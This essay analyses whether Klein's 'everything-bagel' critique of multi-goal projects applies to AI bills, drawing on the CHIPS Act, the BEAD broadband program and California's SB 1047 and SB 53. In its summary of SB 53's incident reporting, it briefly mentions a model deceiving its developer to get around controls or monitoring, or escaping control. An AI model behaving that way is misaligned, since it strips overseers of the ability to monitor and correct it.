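# Everything-Bagel Lawmaking and Multi-Purpose AI Bills

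## The complaint that projects carry too many goals

"Everything-bagel liberalism" is the journalist Ezra Klein's name for the government habit of loading so many worthy goals onto one project that it comes in late, over budget or not at all. Klein coined the phrase in a New York Times column of April 2, 2023, about apartments and computer chips. Legislators have since written many bills on artificial intelligence, and these vary in how many goals they carry. Some have a single aim, such as preventing a catastrophe from the most powerful AI systems, while others combine child safety, copyright and data-center permits. If Klein's complaint is sound for public works, it might also be a reason to prefer the single-aim laws, depending on what exactly the complaint is and what people mean by a narrow law.

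### Klein's two examples

*The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (Klein, 2023) begins with Tahanan, a San Francisco building of 145 studio apartments for people who have long been homeless. It took three years to build and cost less than $400,000 a unit. Affordable projects in the city typically took six years or longer and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a unit, according to the Terner Center for Housing Innovation at the University of California, Berkeley.

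Klein credits private money for the difference. Charles and Helen Schwab gave $50 million on condition that the developers meet those limits on time and cost, and the gift let the project avoid the rules that come with public funds. One city ordinance steers contracts toward firms with less than $7 million in average annual revenue, and so away from the large builders who are good at finishing on schedule. It began in 1984 as a preference for contractors owned by women or minorities, and the city rewrote it around small businesses after California banned such preferences in 1996. Publicly funded projects must also hire locally, buy power from the city's own utility and submit their designs to the Arts Commission. The mayor's disability office then does its own review, although the buildings already comply with federal disability law. Rebecca Foster, whose Housing Accelerator Fund led the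 development, told Klein that the reviewers can arrive when the work is done and find every door threshold two centimeters off, so people wait another couple of months to move in. If the delay makes the project miss a financing deadline, costs can rise by $2 million.

Klein did not deny that each of these rules has a decent reason behind it, but he objected to their combined effect. Government keeps adding goals, each addition brings some cost and delay, and hardly anyone removes an old requirement to make room.

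But Tahanan is only one building, and it had other advantages. A 2017 state law by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote California's bills on frontier AI, let it skip the city's discretionary review, so it got planning approval in four months. A factory in Vallejo built the apartments above the ground floor as modules, which saved time and money. Local construction unions were furious, even though the factory was unionized, and Foster's group decided against modules for its next project. Foster's team estimated that the contracting ordinance and similar requirements could add six to nine months and millions of dollars to a project of this size. Nine months is at most a quarter of the difference in time between Tahanan and its peers. Tahanan shows that building faster and for less money was possible, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the usual delay comes from added goals.

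Klein's other example was the federal CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States. Building and running a factory there costs about 30 percent more over ten years than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, according to the industry's own association, which lobbies for the subsidies. In February 2023 the Commerce Department published its criteria for awarding the money. It asked applicants to plan for child care, for bringing women into construction jobs and for buying from small, minority-owned and veteran-owned suppliers. It also asked for a climate plan and investment in local transit, housing and schools. Klein liked many of these aims but doubted that they belonged in a program whose central problem was cost. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, replied that the aims served the factories themselves.

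Matthew Yglesias had already made much the same argument on March 13, in the newsletter column *Does Joe Biden mean what he says on industrial policy?* He wrote that if chip factories matter as much to national security as the administration said, other causes have to give way. If they don't, he thought it sensible to spend some of the chip money on child care, but officials should stop calling the factories vital.

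The everything-bagel complaint is that a project or policy fails at its main aim because its authors attached many other aims to it. The phrase caught on quickly, but so did a misreading of it. Defenders of the subsidy rules replied that they liked everything bagels. In a follow-up, *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once*, Yglesias answered that a real everything bagel has only a few toppings that go well together, and that nobody was asking for policies with exactly one goal. Klein had made the same point in the original column by warning about the bagel in the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which holds so much that it turns into a black hole. Klein also conceded that adding goals is sometimes right. A critic who makes the complaint therefore has to identify the main aim and show that the additions got in its way.

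Klein and Derek Thompson, a writer at The Atlantic, included the idea in their March 2025 book *Abundance*. Kirkus Reviews reported that they use "everything-bagel liberalism" to mean government weighed down by mandates. The book also discusses Tahanan, which a participant in Asterisk's *Does Abundance Start at Home?* called the star of the housing chapter. The book's program, the abundance agenda, is to remove self-imposed obstacles to building housing, energy, infrastructure and technology. According to Commonweal, Klein and Thompson present it less as a list of policies than as a set of questions, starting with what is scarce that should be plentiful.

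The agenda is wider than the bagel complaint. Much of it concerns procedure, meaning the reviews, hearings and lawsuits that let anyone who dislikes a project stall it. An example from Klein's interview for 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted* involves both themes. Klein said California's unions defend the state's environmental review law because the threat of a lawsuit under it helps them win labor concessions from developers. Klein is broadly pro-union and would rather pursue those standards directly, through labor law. Applied to legislation, that preference would mean passing a separate law for each goal where a separate law would suffice.

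### Two kinds of AI law

A frontier-safety law aims mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Recent US laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The best-known example is California's SB 53, which, according to The New Republic, defines a catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damages. Frontier-safety laws typically require companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* describes this approach as "trust but verify" but warns that publication could expose trade secrets.

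An automated-decision law covers software that makes or shapes decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. In 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, found that this was the most common approach among state legislators seeking to regulate AI. Colorado passed the leading example that year. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's AI Legislation* (2024) explained that the law would require a company using AI in a consequential decision to tell the person concerned, and would let that person appeal an unfavorable outcome and correct wrong data.

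The two sample duties fall on different companies. A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses it on customers, workers or applicants. When a bank buys a program that scores loan applications, the software firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer. SB 53's duty to publish safety protocols falls on developers, while the duty to notify an applicant suits the deployer, since the software firm may never learn the applicant's name. Colorado's 2024 law set obligations for both. The strictest were for high-risk areas, which Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* lists as including education, employment, health, housing and finance.

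An omnibus bill, which belongs to neither kind, joins provisions on several subjects that could each have been a separate bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of early 2026 ran to nearly 300 pages and covered subjects ranging from children's safety to data-center permits, according to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile account from the Foundation for American Innovation.

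Congress can also preempt state laws, which means passing a federal law that displaces them on the same matter. This power rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme, as Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* explains. When Congress has preempted state laws in the past, it has typically supplied a federal rule in their place, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025 originally included no such replacement, but a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 did. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In August, lawmakers were still divided over whether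 states should be able to legislate on AI at all, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026).

### Purposes, coverage and weight

The breadth of an AI law combines at least three quantities, though people speak of it as if it were one. These are the number of purposes the law has, the number of parties it binds (its coverage), and how much it demands of each party (its weight).

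The everything-bagel complaint is about how many purposes a law has, regardless of how many firms it binds or how many of them resent it. Suppose a state requires every employer that screens job applications with software to say so in the job advertisement, which takes only a sentence. This law binds thousands of firms, but the complaint doesn't apply because the law has one purpose. Now suppose another state requires the five largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic misuse, protect children from harmful chatbots, disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs. Those are four purposes, so the complaint applies even though the law binds only five firms.

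Public argument about AI bills often confuses how many purposes a law has with how many sectors it covers or how much it costs. Colorado's 2024 law is the usual example of a broad AI law, and people routinely called it "comprehensive". Yet a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* observed that it focused on one thing, algorithmic discrimination, across many sectors. Algorithmic discrimination is, roughly, software treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* nonetheless complained of "omni-purpose frameworks" in the states and used Colorado as an example. The article may well be right that the law would have cost companies a good deal, but a law with one purpose is not an everything bagel, and its cost can't be reduced by removing extra purposes.

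How burdensome a bill is can also vary separately from how much it covers. New America called the requirements of SB 1047, a California frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "particularly burdensome", and thought Colorado's law might leave developers and deployers more flexibility, even though its coverage was wider. The burden also depends on who has to comply. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg defended SB 53 on the ground that it applies to a small number of very rich firms, for which the cost of compliance is negligible. The same paperwork would be a heavier burden for a ten-person startup.

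Purposes are the hardest of the three to count. Preventing discrimination in hiring and in lending could count as one aim or two, depending on how broadly the aim is stated. A more useful test is whether a provision is separable, meaning that it would work as well if enacted alone. A rule that protects employees who report safety failures is hard to separate from a duty to disclose those failures, because the duty is easier to evade when staff are afraid to speak. The complaint is strongest against provisions like a rule on data-center permits, which would work just as well in its own bill.

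### From buildings to bills

Klein, Thompson and Yglesias do not seem to have addressed whether abundance reasoning favors the frontier-safety laws over automated-decision laws and omnibus bills. None of them appears to have applied the everything-bagel phrase to an AI bill, so applying it to one is an inference from their argument.

Klein's argument is harder to apply to statutes than to building projects. In his examples, government wants something to exist, such as apartments, and anyone can see whether it was built. Most AI laws impose duties on things that private companies are already building. Such a law could fail at its main aim by dying in committee, or by passing and then doing little about the harm it was written to address. Added goals might cause either failure, but evidence that they cause one doesn't show that they cause the other.

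Abundance also has a strand that is wary of restrictive laws in general. In *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), Thompson said that American liberalism had moved since the 1960s from a politics of building to a politics of blocking. Thompson had housing and clean energy in mind, and credited the environmental laws of that period with cleaner air and water. A reader could still classify every AI law as blocking, however many purposes it has.

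One of Thompson's interviewers came close to doing that. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, remarked that abundance had "yet to penetrate" the discussion of AI policy and set out to apply it there. He warned of "procedure-induced paralysis," citing the reporting duties in Colorado's law and the audits in the RAISE Act, a frontier-safety bill then before the New York legislature. Frazier objected to the procedures themselves and to the prospect of fifty states each writing their own. On that view, having only one purpose doesn't make a law better. He proposed rules that set measurable outcomes, within a federal framework that could preempt conflicting state laws. So the most direct use of abundance reasoning on AI law counts against single-purpose laws as well as multi-purpose ones, and it relies on the agenda's complaint about procedure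 without mentioning the everything-bagel criticism.

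## How added goals slow a project, and when they do not

Frazier objects to procedures and Klein objects to surplus goals, but their complaints overlap. An added goal usually slows a project by adding a procedure. For example, a city that wants builders to hire locally has to request, review and approve a hiring plan. The delay to the project depends mainly on what else has to wait for that approval.

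### Approvals in a row

Suppose a project needs n approvals, and each arrives on time with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all arrive on time is p^n. If p is 0.95, that is about 0.60 for ten approvals and about 0.36 for twenty. A project that needs twenty approvals will therefore probably have at least one arrive late, even though each has a 95% chance of being on time.

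Klein had this kind of worry about the chip subsidies. In a passage that the Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted in *Making the Perfect the Enemy of the Good*, he wrote that companies building such expensive factories could manage a child-care mandate, but that mandates could do real damage as they accumulated.

The formula gives the chance of a delay but not its length, which depends on whether the approvals run one after another or at the same time. Ten one-month reviews take ten months in sequence, but only one month if they all start on the same day, because parallel reviews take only as long as the slowest one. If two of the reviews each run a month over, the sequential project takes twelve months and the parallel one takes two. The chance that every review finishes on time is 0.60 in both cases.

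An added goal delays a project most when all other work has to stop until the goal is approved. Klein described late disability inspections in San Francisco that kept tenants from moving in until the builder had fixed the doors. A goal causes less delay if officials can check it while a longer step is under way, and almost none if it only adds a paragraph to a plan the applicant had to write anyway.

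Real approvals are also rarely independent. When one short-staffed office handles all of them, they tend to be late together, so the chance that all arrive on time is higher than p^n. In that case, hiring more staff may speed up the project more than dropping a goal would.

### One instrument for several targets

Even if every approval is on time, a single policy may be unable to meet several goals. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen explained why in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). Let y be a list of targets, such as the numbers of factories and child-care places, and x a list of instruments that government can set, such as the size of a subsidy. If the effects are linear, then y = Ax, where A is a table of each instrument's effect on each target. Government can reach any combination of targets it likes only if it has at least as many independent instruments as targets. An instrument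 is independent if no mixture of the others would have the same effects.

In a hypothetical example, each $1 billion of subsidy brings two chip factories and, because of a condition on the money, 100 child-care places. A government that wants exactly ten factories and 2,000 places can't get both with the subsidy alone. Spending $5 billion brings ten factories but only 500 places, while spending $20 billion brings 2,000 places but 40 factories. If the government also has a separate child-care grant that brings 3,000 places for each $1 billion, it can meet both targets with $5 billion of subsidy and $500 million of grants.

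Although each condition is arguably an instrument of its own, since officials can make it stricter or looser, a company must accept or refuse the whole package. Any condition that costs the company money uses up part of a subsidy meant to offset the high cost of building in the United States. Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring that multiple objectives dilute a subsidy. The blogger Noah Smith suggested a remedy in Noahpinion's *Industrial policy doesn't have to succeed right away*. If the government wants more businesses owned by women, he wrote, it could subsidize loans to them or help them find contracts, and let chip companies divide up their building work efficiently.

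A bill with six separate duties can satisfy Tinbergen's rule, which calls for at least one policy instrument per target. If each duty has its own requirement and penalty, the bill contains six instruments for six aims, and legislators can tighten one without changing the rest. A law would break the rule if it gave an agency one power, such as refusing licenses, and told the agency to use it to advance six aims. The rule applies only to governments with exact targets. A government that would accept some progress on each aim may get it from a single subsidy.

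### Goals that are easy to measure

Added goals can also draw attention away from the main one. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this multitask problem in a 1991 article about employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a strong reward for the measured task reduces effort on the others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. An employer can respond by weakening the reward or by giving the tasks to different people.

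The same thing could happen with a subsidy or a law. An official can see at once whether a company has submitted its child-care plan, but it takes years to find out whether the company's chips will be competitive. An agency enforcing an AI law can easily count the notices companies have posted, but it needs expertise to judge whether a developer tested its model properly. If the same few people do both jobs, they may spend their time on the notices. This argument applies only when the tasks compete for time. Where one task helps with another, as when training workers also speeds up construction, rewarding the measurable one does no harm.

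### The chip factories

The CHIPS Act became law on August 9, 2022, and the Commerce Department published its conditions the following February. It signed its first preliminary agreement with a company in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the law passed. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the department had to set up a new office, consult interested parties, develop a strategy and review applications before making that award. It then moved quickly, and by the end of January 2025 it had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects.

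Some factories also fell behind schedule. The Congressional Research Service, in *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), attributed the delays to uncertainty about federal money, shortages of skilled workers, customer demand and planning for environmental effects. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, postponed production at its first Phoenix factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who could install the equipment. It delayed its second Phoenix factory by at least a year and blamed, among other things, uncertainty over its award. Samsung postponed its factory in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025 while it waited for its federal money.

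Child care and supplier diversity are not among those causes, but they could explain why the money came late. Officials had to negotiate the social plans along with everything else, and one applicant said in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected." There seems to be no public estimate of how much of the 25 months went to those plans. The well-known child-care condition applied only to companies seeking more than $150 million, as the Bipartisan Policy Center noted in *Expanding Child Care Access with the CHIPS Act*.

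The conditions don't appear to have driven companies away. The magazine Washington Monthly reported that the department received some 600 statements of interest, and that the companies together wanted $70 billion, nearly double what was available. TSMC's first Phoenix plant is now running, with better yields than the company's plants in Taiwan. For many firms, then, the subsidy was worth more than the trouble of meeting the conditions. But the conditions may still have made the subsidies larger, and any company that would have accepted less money without them would have left more for other factories.

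The Trump administration has since loosened some of the terms. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that nine companies had agreed to changes in their workforce plans, including the removal of child-care requirements. None of the amendments GAO reviewed gave an existing project an earlier final completion date. One company delayed two projects by two years so that it could add another elsewhere that would open sooner. This is a weak test of whether the requirements slowed projects, because the companies had already planned their factories before the requirements were removed. By April 2026 they had received $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of the direct funding, and had met every milestone by its binding due date, though they reached some later than planned.

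### The broadband program

The federal broadband program is a better test, because a later administration removed nearly all of its added goals at once. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, in the infrastructure law of November 15, 2021, with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to homes and businesses that lacked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, would divide the money among 56 states and territories, which would choose companies to build the networks. In March 2025, when Klein recited the program's 14 stages on Jon Stewart's podcast, it had not yet connected any homes.

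NTIA's May 2022 rules went well beyond the statute. States had to collect labor plans, reach out to businesses owned by women and minorities, assess climate threats, consult community groups and write a plan for middle-class affordability. The rules also favored fiber-optic cable over wireless and satellite service. Several commentators sympathetic to Klein cited BEAD as an example of everything-bagel liberalism. Klein put more weight on the number of stages, and after critics challenged his account, he acknowledged that congressional Republicans had insisted on some of them.

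Washington Monthly's *The Broadband Story Abundance Liberals Like Ezra Klein Got Wrong* (2025), which drew on interviews with nearly two dozen officials and experts, traced most of the delay to other causes. The Senate rejected a White House proposal for one national program and routed the money through the states. It also made NTIA wait for a new map of internet coverage before dividing the money. A company that lost the bidding for part of the map filed legal challenges that lasted until September 2022. The first version of the map came out that November full of errors, and in some states it counted sheds and barns as places needing internet. NTIA allocated the money in late June 2023, so this step took nearly half the time between the law's passage and the end of Biden's term.

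Senators wanted the map to give each state a fair share, and Republicans also wanted it to keep subsidized networks from competing with existing ones. The Free State Foundation (2025), which disputed the magazine's account, defended the Republicans' aim as a sensible guard against waste. Senators made every state wait for the map so that the money would be spent accurately, which is a different kind of goal from the social ones that critics of BEAD usually have in mind.

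State officials told the magazine that those social goals took little time. A state could satisfy the outreach rule by advertising the program through groups such as the Houston Hispanic Chamber of Commerce. The labor rule required, at minimum, a written plan from each bidder for obeying employment law, and the climate assessment covered whether cables would survive local weather. Eric Frederick, who runs Michigan's broadband office, said the hard part was dividing the state into areas that companies would want to bid on. Sascha Meinrath, a professor who advised several states, said network design was 90 percent of the work. The paperwork for the added goals could proceed during the design work, which would have taken as long without the paperwork.

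The rule on cheap service was different because NTIA withheld approval of a state's whole plan until the dispute over the rule was settled. Congress required each subsidized network to offer a low-cost option, and NTIA went further by requiring states to set a price or a formula. Virginia resisted for more than a year. Texas, which also objected to limits on wireless providers, became the last state to win approval, in November 2024. The rule delayed only some states, however, and by then eight others were already committing funds and Louisiana had finished.

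This account has limits. Washington Monthly has long argued that corporate power is the bigger obstacle, and it spoke to the heads of only five state offices. Klein reports that one official thought he had spent 40 to 50 percent of his working hours on internal rules that did nothing for the project. Klein didn't say which rules, so they could have served social goals or been ordinary procedure. Added goals might also slow a program by scaring off builders, which state officials wouldn't see in their own workload. NTIA's new leaders later made this charge, though participation was strong in the three states that had finished choosing builders by early 2025.

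The Trump administration froze the program in January 2025 and rewrote it that summer. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), dated June 6, removed the labor, climate, outreach and affordability rules, the limits on data caps, and the preference for fiber. States could no longer set the price of the low-cost plan. If the added goals had been the main obstacle, the program should have sped up after they were removed.

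But the notice also made every state choose its builders again, even states that had already finished. *What Happened to Accelerated BEAD?* (2026), on the industry blog POTs and PANs, put the delay from starting over at nearly a year. Louisiana won approval for its new plan on November 7, 2025, and had a working tower on May 1, 2026, according to a timeline in Inside Towers' *Nextlink Claims First Activation of BEAD Tower*. The tower went live the day after it received federal environmental clearance, which came ten weeks after the state first paid out construction money. That clearance was a serial approval, but it was required by a general environmental law and was unrelated to the goals that NTIA added in 2022.

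The first customer got service in May 2026, four and a half years after Biden signed the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Nebraska's Vistabeam Turns on BEAD Connection* (2026) reported that a wireless company had upgraded three radios near Ogallala, which can serve 93 homes and businesses. Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, credited the removal of "extralegal red tape." In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth in Ogallala, Nebraska*, she pointed out that the old rules had excluded this type of wireless service altogether. Dropping a condition did matter for that customer, although the condition concerned technology, not labor or climate.

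The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors less regulation, argued in *BEAD and the cost of conditions* that BEAD began connecting people when Washington stepped back, but conceded that the reform itself sent all 56 states and territories back to resubmit their proposals. AEI's *The Haphazard Road to Rural Broadband* recounts that NTIA had always expected the program to take six years, and that its early presentations put construction in 2026 and beyond. The first connections therefore came roughly on the original schedule, after a year in which one administration both removed the added goals and restarted the bidding. This timing doesn't show how fast BEAD would have gone with its goals intact and no restart, or with neither the goals nor the restart.

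NTIA approved the last state plan, from Illinois, in August 2026. The approved plans would spend $18.19 billion to serve 3.79 million locations, 63 percent of them by fiber and 22 percent by satellite (Neenan, *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend*, 2026). Data problems had continued into July, when NTIA told states to revise their satellite awards because new figures showed fewer eligible locations (Quinlan, *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*, 2026). About $21 billion was left over, and in September the agency announced another round for places the program had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). States received lists of possible locations in early November, starting a process that Neenan expected to take nine months (*States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026).

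Roth attributed the leftover money to choosing the cheapest technology, so the old rules may well have added more expense than delay. However, choosing by price brings back the multitask problem, because NTIA can measure a bid's price on the day of the award but not how well the network will serve people in twenty years. Washington Monthly noted that satellites need replacing every five to seven years, while fiber can last for decades. A program with a single aim can still go wrong if officials reward the part that is easiest to measure.

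### What added goals can buy

Some projects couldn't go ahead without added goals, most simply because the goals win votes. Yglesias accepts that legislators sometimes have to trade provisions to assemble a majority, and thinks it pointless to get angry about it. Added goals can also lose votes. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Yes/No*, a debate over the child-care condition, the opposing side noted that the CHIPS Act had drawn support from both parties. It called the condition a bait and switch that would make the program lose such support in future.

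Local consent is harder to win by legislation. In its defense of the CHIPS conditions, Washington Monthly compared two projects in New York. Amazon negotiated in secret for $3 billion in state and city incentives to put a headquarters in Queens and offered a handful of community benefits. It withdrew in February 2019 after a public outcry. State legislators had that failure in mind when they designed a $10 billion fund for chipmakers. To qualify, a company had to create at least 500 jobs, cut its greenhouse gas emissions, train low-income workers and pay prevailing construction wages. Two months after the fund became law in August 2022, Micron announced a $100 billion investment in the town of Clay.

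The magazine concluded that conditions on public money can make a project politically possible. Comparing Amazon with Micron is not enough to support that conclusion, because the two projects differed in many ways besides their conditions. Amazon wanted land in a dense part of New York City that was already planned for other uses, while Micron chose Clay partly for its reliable water. Micron has since postponed the opening of its first factory there from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, a delay that the Congressional Research Service covers in its discussion of labor shortages. Still, Amazon's experience shows that a deal with few conditions can fail completely.

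Other added goals serve the main aim directly. Raimondo told Klein that a new chip factory needs 7,000 to 9,000 workers when hardly anyone in the building trades is unemployed, so companies would have to attract women, which meant thinking about child care. A Micron executive said that he lost sleep over staffing the factories, and that the company was building a day-care center across the street from its Idaho headquarters. Yglesias found it ridiculous to think that a federal mandate would make hiring easier. Micron's day-care center supports his view as much as Raimondo's, since a company with a good reason to provide child care may do so without a rule. A rule helps more when companies underestimate a problem. TSMC might have benefited from an earlier push on training, because it ended up short of skilled installers and in a dispute with Arizona's construction unions, which it settled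 partly by supporting a training program. The CWA, the main union for telecommunications workers, made a similar case for BEAD's labor rules, arguing that good jobs would have attracted and kept a trained workforce.

Washington Monthly gave two further reasons for conditions. They can protect the public's money, for example by making a company prove that it has planned for water and workers, or by limiting payments to shareholders. They can also give the public a return, as when the CHIPS program required companies to share profits above a certain level. The magazine accepted that too many conditions can strangle a project, and thought government should work out which ones are worth having. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, defended the everything bagel more firmly, and by name. Its version combined climate action, union jobs, American-made goods, and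 racial and economic equity.

David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, made a longer-term argument in his essay "A Liberalism That Builds Power." He noted that the United States went from importing liquefied natural gas to dominating its export in less than a decade. He concluded that the country still knows how to build, and he attributed the gas industry's success to its political power. He therefore wanted government to use subsidies, standards and reviews to give unions, environmental groups and community organizations a stake in what it builds, so that they would form a coalition strong enough to get later projects built. If he is right, a goal that slows one factory may speed up later ones.

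Klein replied in a July 2023 column, which the Star Tribune ran as *I want a 'liberalism that builds.' What's wrong with that?* He doubted the comparison with gas, since apartment buildings have to stand in residential neighborhoods and export terminals don't. He also asked what happens when members of the coalition disagree. Modular housing, for example, creates work for unions in factories and takes it from unions on building sites. But his main objection was that Dayen had considered only how groups gain power. "Power is lost when projects fail," Klein wrote, and the groups Dayen wants to strengthen are the ones that lose it. If voters come to associate union labor with unfinished railways, they will elect people who weaken unions.

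His example was a collapsed section of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, which Pennsylvania rebuilt with union labor within weeks. Governor Josh Shapiro had used emergency powers to suspend any state rule that would delay the work. Robert Kuttner, a co-founder of The American Prospect, thought the same event supported Dayen. He argued that unions will campaign against red tape once government brings them into a project, and that much of the delay in regulation comes from corporations that have captured the process. The repair fits both arguments, because Shapiro kept one added goal, union labor, and suspended the procedures that served many others. It was also an emergency, when few people object to haste. On most projects, it takes longer to learn whether a concession wins more support than the delay loses.

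### Three gates for a statute

Most of a statute's requirements don't have to be met in sequence. Once a law is in force, an employer can notify job applicants that it uses screening software whether or not an AI developer has finished its safety audit, even if the same act imposes both duties. But there are three points at which a bill's provisions may have to advance together, and at each of them one troublesome provision can stop the rest.

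A legislature votes on a bill's final text as a whole, and a governor can usually strike out single items only from spending bills. Suppose a bill has six provisions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of provoking an opponent who can kill the bill. The bill then survives with probability 0.95^6, or about 0.74. This calculation omits the supporters each provision brings, who may outweigh the risk. An added provision can therefore make passage more or less likely, depending on who cares about it and how much power they have.

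Added goals can cause delay at the rulemaking stage only if the legislature leaves the details to an agency. If one small office has to write rules on children's chatbots, hiring software and catastrophic risk, it will probably take them up one at a time, and the last set will wait for the others. Because of the multitask problem, the office may also start with whatever is easiest to write or measure. Legislators can avoid this delay by assigning the subjects to different agencies, or by making the duties specific enough to need no further rules.

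The last point at which added goals can cause delay is the date the law takes effect. When a bill sets one date for all its duties, companies that aren't ready for the hardest duty have a reason to ask for more time, and a postponement delays the easy duties as well. If legislators keep the date for the sake of the easy duties, the hard one may begin before anyone can comply. A bill can instead give each duty its own date, so that a dispute over one need not delay the others.

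## What the narrow frontier-safety laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed another, SB 53, exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The bills have nearly the same purposes, but SB 1047 would have required far more of developers than SB 53 does. Comparing them helps show whether Newsom's decisions depended on the bills' purposes or on how much they required.

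### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if its training, including any later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold so far, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

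The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Software that unfairly turned down a million job applicants would fall outside this definition, regardless of how much they lost.

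Each large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

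The law sets no standard for any of these practices. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch" because developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. However, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. It can loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

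Every frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. For smaller companies, the report has seven items, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, most of which a product page would include anyway. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

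Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
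- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a small developer that fails to publish its transparency report owes nothing under the clause.

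### What Newsom vetoed, and why

SB 1047 would have applied to models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update the list of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model. If a model caused serious harm, its developer could have owed 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

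SB 53 contains none of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill was too narrow. He wrote that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. But in the next paragraph he objected that the bill was also too broad, because it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

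Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported Newsom's objection that the bill targeted only large and expensive models. CCIA, an industry association, recalled in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that Newsom had found the bill too broadly written. Newsom's veto message supports both readings. He objected that the bill covered too few models and too many of their uses, but not that it had too many purposes.

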